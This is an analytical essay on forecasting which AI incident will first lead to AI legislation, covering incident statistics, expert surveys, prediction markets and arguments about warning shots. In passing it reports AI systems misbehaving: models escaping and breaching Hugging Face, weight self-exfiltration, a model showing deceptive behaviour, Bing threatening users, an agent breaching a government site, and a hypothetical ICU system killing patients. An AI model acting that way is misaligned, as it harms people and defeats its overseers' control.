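The rate of mass casualties, which the table puts at one incident in 20 years, is the least reliable number in the example. The databases contain few possible cases, and those are disputable. For instance, Atherton lists an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Whether the strike counts depends on how much of the decision one attributes to the system.

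When an event is too rare to count, statisticians can try to estimate its rate from smaller events of the same type. This is difficult if the sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare extremes account for much of the total harm. Deaths in wars and losses from earthquakes are distributed this way. The largest can be thousands of times the typical one, whereas nobody is even ten times as tall as the average person.

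The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is more than *x* times the minimum size is *x*^(−*a*). A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. Cebrian and colleagues use this distribution in a simulation of regulators handling reports of AI risks, with an *a* of 3 for reports from ordinary users and 1.5 for reports from experts. At these values, one in a million user reports exceeds 100 times the minimum damage, compared with one in a thousand expert reports. They chose the values to look realistic and did not estimate them from actual harm.

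Terrorism has much better data. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a record of more than 13,000 deadly attacks worldwide since 1968. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack. Clauset and Woodard estimated that the probability of at least one attack of that size during the period was between 11 and 35 per cent. They fitted several types of curve to the largest attacks, and repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the estimate varied.

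Given the earlier record, then, the attacks were not practically impossible. But thousands of deadly attacks, all measured in the same unit, still left a threefold uncertainty about the largest ones. The curves, which agree closely where there are many attacks, diverge where there are few.

The uncertainty would be far greater for AI. The standard error of an estimate of *a* is roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of events. If the true *a* is 1.5, the estimated chance that an incident exceeds 100 times the minimum would typically fall between about 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,250 with 1,000 severe incidents. With ten incidents, it would typically fall between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 9,000.

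Measuring the severity of an AI harm is hard. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Deaths are easy to compare, but a ruined reputation, a stolen pension and a wrongful arrest have no common unit.

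Past incidents also came mostly from less capable systems. Using them to forecast the size of future incidents assumes that the same causes that produced a fake video or a robotaxi crash could, with enough bad luck, produce a mass-casualty attack. That seems unlikely, because a disaster of that size would probably require abilities that earlier models lacked. A curve fitted to earlier incidents can't predict when models would gain those abilities.

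In the invented example, raising the rate of mass-casualty incidents from one in 100 years to one in five years raises their chance of coming first from 1 to 18 per cent. Milder kinds of harm remain more likely to come first throughout that range. The rarest and worst incidents may therefore matter enormously for how much harm AI eventually does, but much less for which harm changes the law first. Better conversion probabilities would help more than better counts in forecasting which harm comes first, but they will have to come largely from expert judgement until there are many more AI laws to study.

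## Expert predictions of the first decisive AI incident, and their record

Incident counts cannot be used to estimate how likely an incident is to lead to regulation, so any forecast of the first decisive AI incident depends heavily on judgement. People have made such forecasts in forum threads, conference talks, expert surveys and on betting sites. Many named a kind of incident but gave no date or probability, which makes their forecasts hard to score. The forecasters who can be scored predicted fairly well which dangers would worry officials, but their main mistake was to expect governments to wait for a disaster before acting.

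### Guesses about the kind of incident

In a 2024 forum discussion, people who work on AI safety asked which warning shots would be enough to convince people to change course. One participant suggested a model caught copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) out of its developer's computers. Another replied that American security officials might see this as an odd fault that the company had already fixed. The second participant expected officials to worry more about a sudden military advance, or about an AI system that could design new weapons of mass destruction, had found impressive software flaws, or had broken into critical infrastructure.

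The answer about software flaws was close to what happened with Mythos two years later. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes someone from the national security world as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." The prediction that officials would be unconcerned by an escaping model was less accurate. Members of Congress published two bills within two days of OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face breach, although the White House later asked companies only for voluntary promises.

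In June 2026, a panel at a privacy professionals' conference in Dublin discussed which shock would lead to more regulation. Bracy reports that the panel focused on three candidates: AI-enabled cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure, especially banking.

Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expected more incidents to bring more regulation. California and New York passed stricter chatbot laws within five months. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute was less sure that regulators could easily act on such harms. Social media regulators had needed whistleblowers and internal studies, and chatbot conversations are even more private. In the Setzer and Raine cases, however, the families had access to the conversations and published parts of them through lawsuits.

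Whitehead also worried about a loss of confidence in banks, and pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed within 48 hours in 2023 without AI being involved. That scenario has not yet been tested. The other two predictions were fairly safe to make by June 2026, because Mythos had already alarmed governments and several states had chatbot laws.

Larger surveys have mostly asked which harms will be worst, not which will first lead to regulation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks were among the five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years. They agreed less about priorities. According to IDM's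 *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, only 26.8 per cent put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, and no risk was chosen more often. Fake nudes of schoolgirls led to a national statute, though they would probably rank low on any list of catastrophes.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) expected the next shocks to come from biological weapons, open models whose safeguards anyone can remove, and a shortage of computing power. The article appeared on 22 July, a day after OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped. It did not list loss of control, though it mentioned that some of the most serious risks might come from what companies do with models internally. The three predictions had no deadline, so they could still come true.

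### Probabilities from panels and markets

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports one of the few direct estimates of how much an AI incident would affect regulation. The estimate came from a two-day workshop in 2023 that Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Participants gave a 30 per cent chance that, by 2025, the United States would limit the computing power used to train models if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10 per cent if none did. Only five or six people answered a typical question.

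The United States imposed no such limits, which fits both figures. It is also unclear which figure applied, because the workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as any disaster that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. British ministers condemned the Grok images in January 2026, so even that scandal could arguably count.

The same participants gave a 15 per cent chance that by 2026 the United States would require companies to report large training runs. President Biden ordered such reporting about five months later, in October 2023, without a disaster to prompt it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

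The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is more recent and better documented. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 16 per cent chance by 2031. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

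The institute also asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government put Mythos and Fable under export controls. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so forecasters who had correctly expected fast government action got no credit for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes this as a familiar problem on prediction markets, where people lose otherwise good bets on technicalities.

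A similar problem affects *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. It stood at 40 per cent in mid-June 2026, with five traders. A yes answer requires a legal order before 2027, and cases where a company complies with a request don't count. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol that month. Most accounts describe a government request, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred the release. The answer may depend on which account is correct.

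Stricter rules can make a question easier to settle but less informative. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) had three main conditions:

- Credible reports had to describe the attack as AI-enabled or something similar.
- A government, a major security firm or a comparable body had to attribute it to a state or a group with links to one.
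- It had to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country, for example by stopping a service for two hours.

The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4 per cent, and the event did not happen by the 1 July 2026 deadline. But an attack by criminals would not have counted, however much damage it did, and neither would an attack by a state unless someone had reported that it used AI.

How prediction markets on AI disasters resolve often depends on what "caused by AI" means. In October 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 25 per cent chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths would meet the threshold. In comments on an earlier copy of the question, users asked whether the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which crashed millions of computers, would count if a chatbot had written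 the faulty code. One reply was that it probably wouldn't if a person had reviewed and submitted the code. By that standard, much of the damage done by AI-written software would not count as an AI disaster.

Small prediction markets can also give inconsistent probabilities. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found one that put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56 per cent, while a related market put the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55 per cent. The second figure should not be lower than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

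Forecasts about legislation have moved little. A Metaculus question by will_aldred and Lawrence, *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, has a deadline of 2030. It stood at 83 per cent in October 2024 and at 85 per cent in June 2026, after Mythos. Forecasters may already have expected such a shock, or few of them may have returned to update their answers. Experts were much more doubtful about broader laws. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts, who thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years.

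### Leicht on attacks that nobody links to AI

Few of these forecasts explain how an incident would turn into a law. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that the most feared ones would. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an undated essay written after DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir in early 2025, makes roughly this argument:

1. Safeguards will prevent most small-scale misuse, so the first visible attack may come from a determined group and be too destructive to serve as a mild warning.
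2. Near misses rarely make national headlines.
3. An AI-assisted cyberattack or pandemic looks like an ordinary one at first, and investigators may need years to establish AI's part in it.
4. Political attention peaks when the harm happens. By the time anyone blames AI, governments will have responded with better network security or more vaccines, and the policy window will have closed.
5. If an AI harm does get attention, it may well be a lesser one, such as a deepfake. Politicians will then take sides and write laws with that harm in mind, which leaves less room to respond to a worse one.

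The strongest reply is that AI companies can often identify AI's part in an attack quickly. OpenAI named its own models five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to do about 80–90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign. But attackers can avoid leaving records with an AI company by running an open model on their own computers, or obscure those records by splitting the work among several accounts, and a company might choose not to disclose what it knows. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, AI's part in it was not immediately clear. Leicht's point about attribution therefore looks stronger for deliberate misuse than for loss of control, where the developer usually has the records.

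Events in 2026 weakened the claim that near misses do little to drive regulation. Mythos led to an executive order without causing a disaster. Leicht was right that near misses do little to move voters, but officials acted before voters demanded it. The claim that the first harm uses up the opportunity to regulate also looks weaker, because California passed a much stronger chatbot law 11 months after its first one, and the bills in Congress became stricter between July and December.

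Leicht's expectation that deepfakes would make headlines before graver harms fits the record, but it took little foresight, because the Senate had already passed the Take It Down Act once before R1 came out.

By July 2026 Leicht's emphasis had changed. In their article, he and Phillips-Robins call Mythos a warning shot and worry about a rushed overreaction as well as a failure to act. One of their examples is a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, that companies should have to prove models safe before release, as drug makers do.

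### Elmore on an unprepared public

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people could hear about an AI disaster and still learn nothing useful from it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a scenario in which an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it decides they would be better off dead. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

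The story rests on the argument that people interpret events using beliefs they already have. Most people's beliefs about AI would not make the meaning of such a disaster obvious, so they would usually respond with confusion, misplaced blame or acceptance. A warning shot works only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. Campaigners therefore have to explain the danger beforehand, as they would have to even if no disaster came.

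Elmore's main evidence is a set of failures by experts. Many AI safety researchers had said that deceptive behaviour in a model would be a reason to stop development. When an Anthropic experiment found such behaviour, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. A comment on Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who considers the idea of a "warning shot" circular because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, and many people found it funny.

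The best reply is that a law may need only a few prepared people. Hardly anyone followed the American drug bill in the 1930s, but officials and campaigners had it ready when the elixir deaths came. A parent whose child has died can also persuade legislators without a theory of AI risk. Stefan Torges, another commenter, points out that ChatGPT led to a burst of policymaking, but agrees that using such moments takes a lot of groundwork and that much of the resulting policy did not last.

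The Hugging Face breach partly supports Elmore's argument. Most participants in the August focus groups had never heard of it, but many were horrified once somebody explained it, so a short explanation could achieve some of what years of campaigning would. Preparation mattered, as Elmore says, but it mattered most among the legislators and staff whose bills appeared within days.

### A checklist for warning shots

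A 2026 forum analysis examines whether a warning shot for superintelligence will come early enough and whether effective action will follow. It grades possible events on seven conditions. The event should be likely, timely, visceral, sudden, and unexpected, and people should attribute it to AI and turn against AI development because of it. The analysis does not grade an eighth condition, that somebody has a suitable response ready, because this depends less on the type of event.

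No candidate does well on everything.

- A pandemic would be frightening and sudden, but scientists might never establish that AI had helped to create the virus. AI would probably also help to develop the vaccine, which would improve its reputation.
- A cyberattack on infrastructure makes an impression if it disrupts daily life. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline affected only its billing systems, but the company stopped pumping fuel, and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. After an AI attack, governments might simply buy more AI for defence.
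- Armed robots suppressing a crowd would make shocking pictures, but people have been getting used to drones for years, and many would blame the police or the manufacturer.
- A military success with AI would probably make other governments want the same systems.

The analysis concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

Such a long list of conditions makes any single event look unlikely to be decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the seven conditions, independently of the others. It would have a 21 per cent chance of meeting all seven, but ten such incidents would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one that did. Neither calculation is realistic, because the conditions are related and the same political obstacles could defeat every incident. Even so, the pessimistic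 conclusion depends heavily on how many incidents there will be.

Several incidents can also meet the conditions together. Mythos made officials aware of what AI could do, and the Hugging Face breach gave them a sudden event clearly caused by AI. The analysis allows for this at the end, where it suggests that effective governance might come in many steps.

Its standard for success is also much higher than the passing of a law, because it requires measures that would prevent extinction. A statute on audits and incident reports would probably not meet that standard, but it would still be an AI law driven by an incident.

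Events in 2026 give some support to the worry that people would respond with more AI. Software makers such as Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software, and the head of Hugging Face responded to the breach by asking for models with fewer restrictions. In the post *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of a think tank on these issues also complains that Fable drew policymakers' attention to the wrong risks.

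### Krueger on attention without a disaster

David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejects the assumption that governments will act only after a catastrophe. Krueger has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Krueger thinks the public's main problem is inattention rather than indifference, so smaller incidents and well-publicised warnings can be enough to prompt action. Job losses could also create pressure to restrict AI, even if humans don't lose control of it.

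Krueger argues mainly from politicians' self-interest. Politicians can usually wait for a disaster before acting because it will happen to somebody else. A sufficiently bad AI incident could kill them too, so if they understand the danger, they should treat it like a possible war. Krueger compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

But governments that understood the power of nuclear weapons raced to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on how to achieve it. Politicians who come to believe that AI is extremely powerful might likewise try to get it first.

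The argument that a warning shot will lead to regulation also depends on it convincing politicians, and some people are very hard to convince. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They said that even a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people would raise their estimate only to about 0.25 per cent.

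The record for 2026 supports Krueger's argument that a law does not need a disaster. The American government imposed its toughest controls in June, before the Hugging Face breach, and Britain's prime minister proposed an international agreement mainly because of what AI might soon do. The record gives less support to the idea that attention is enough for a binding law. The June controls lasted about two weeks, Britain's proposal is still only a proposal, and Congress has passed nothing on frontier models. Krueger does not argue that a law needs no incident at all, since Krueger's examples of things that draw attention include the breach.

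Krueger's suggestion about jobs remains untested. ChinaTalk's interview with Leicht, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, discusses why even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics.

### How the predictions have done

| Made | Prediction | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US limits on training compute by 2025: 10%, or 30% after a moderate catastrophe | No limits |
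| 2023 | US requires reports of large training runs by 2026: 15% | Required in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| 2024 | AI hacking would alarm US officials more than a model copying itself | Mostly right about hacking; an escape led to bills but no federal statute |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | A state's AI-enabled cyberattack disrupts a G20 country's infrastructure: 4% at the close | Did not happen by the deadline |
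| January 2026 | Leicht: deadlock in Congress before the midterms, a brief window after them, then chaos | Right about the deadlock; stronger bills since, but no law |
| March 2026 | Comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years | None yet, but too early to judge |
| June 2026 | Cyberattacks, harm to children or infrastructure failures as the next shock | New laws on children; executive measures and bills on cyber risks |
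| June 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts a model's initial release by 2030: 50% | Close calls within weeks of the survey |
| July 2026 | A major AI bill unlikely to pass Congress in 2026 | Right so far |

This table probably overrepresents correct predictions. A forum comment that anticipated Mythos is easy to find, while thousands that anticipated something else have been forgotten. If 100 commentators had each picked one of the six kinds of incident at random, about 17 would have been right, and their guesses could now be mistaken for foresight.

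People who name several shocks without giving probabilities have a similar advantage. The Dublin panel's three broad candidates cover a large share of the AI incidents that could plausibly make the news. A prediction with no deadline is even safer, because nobody can ever mark it wrong.

Probabilities are better, but one result is very little evidence of their accuracy. The RAND forecasters' 4 per cent looks good now that the attack has not happened, but if the true chance had been 20 per cent, there would still have been no attack four times out of five. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The 4 per cent forecast scores 0.0016 and a 20 per cent forecast would have scored 0.04, but the comparison is meaningful only when averaged over dozens of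 questions, and nobody has asked that many about which AI incidents lead to laws.

### What is easier and harder to forecast

The content of a rule is probably the easiest part to forecast, because legislators usually publish drafts first. Anyone who read the July 2026 bills could have guessed that the December bills would include audits and incident reports. Some details still changed quickly, such as the FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws.

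Forecasters can also narrow down the kind of incident, as long as the categories are broad and the question specifies the kind of law. Harm to children is a good guess for what will prompt the next state law on chatbots. For a national law on frontier models it is a poor guess, and cyberattacks and loss of control are better ones, though a single incident can involve both.

Predicting which country will act first is harder. Governments with an existing regulator and a secure majority can move quickly, which narrows the list, but much also depends on where the incident happens, and that is largely luck. Some campaigners argued that the Hugging Face breach would have had far more effect if the victim had been a hospital or a government agency. Australia's government announced a regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, while American officials responded to the Hugging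 Face breach with a voluntary accord. These cases fit the campaigners' argument but don't prove it, since there are only two and the governments are very different.

Dates are the hardest part to predict. The experts' middle range for the first restriction on a model's release was 2028 to 2034, but the American government came very close to imposing one two days after they finished answering. Elections are the main exception because their dates are set in advance, so Leicht could predict in January that a policy window might open in November.

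### Questions that could be settled

People would dispute the answer to a question such as "Which AI incident will cause the first national law on frontier models?" Nobody can observe whether the law would have passed without a given incident, several incidents will usually have preceded it, and different incidents may explain different sections of the law. A panel of judges could vote on the answer, but forecasters would then be predicting the judges' opinions.

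It is better to ask about things that anyone can look up. These three draft questions do so:

1. **Will the United States enact a binding law on testing AI models by 21 July 2028?** The answer is yes if a federal statute signed after 1 January 2027 sets a penalty for a company that releases or internally uses a model without testing it first. The duty must depend on the model's training cost, the computing power used to train it or the developer's revenue. Executive orders and voluntary agreements do not count. The deadline is two years after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach.
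2. **If such a law passes, will its official record mention the breach?** The answer is yes if the statute, or a House or Senate committee report on it, names both OpenAI and Hugging Face in the same sentence.
3. **How many named victims will appear in bills?** Take the first 50 people whom the AI Incident Database names as victims of incidents that happened in 2027. Count how many of them the text of a bill in Congress or a state legislature names by the end of 2028.

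None of these questions measures whether an incident caused a law. The first covers the date and content of a law, and the second covers whether lawmakers cited a particular incident. The first question's strict wording would also exclude a law that covered models because of their abilities rather than their cost or size, even if most people thought it was the kind of law the question was about.

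The third question is the most useful for estimating conversion probabilities because its list of victims is fixed before anyone knows which of them will become famous, so cases that lead to nothing are still counted. However, it covers only bills and only victims whose names are public.
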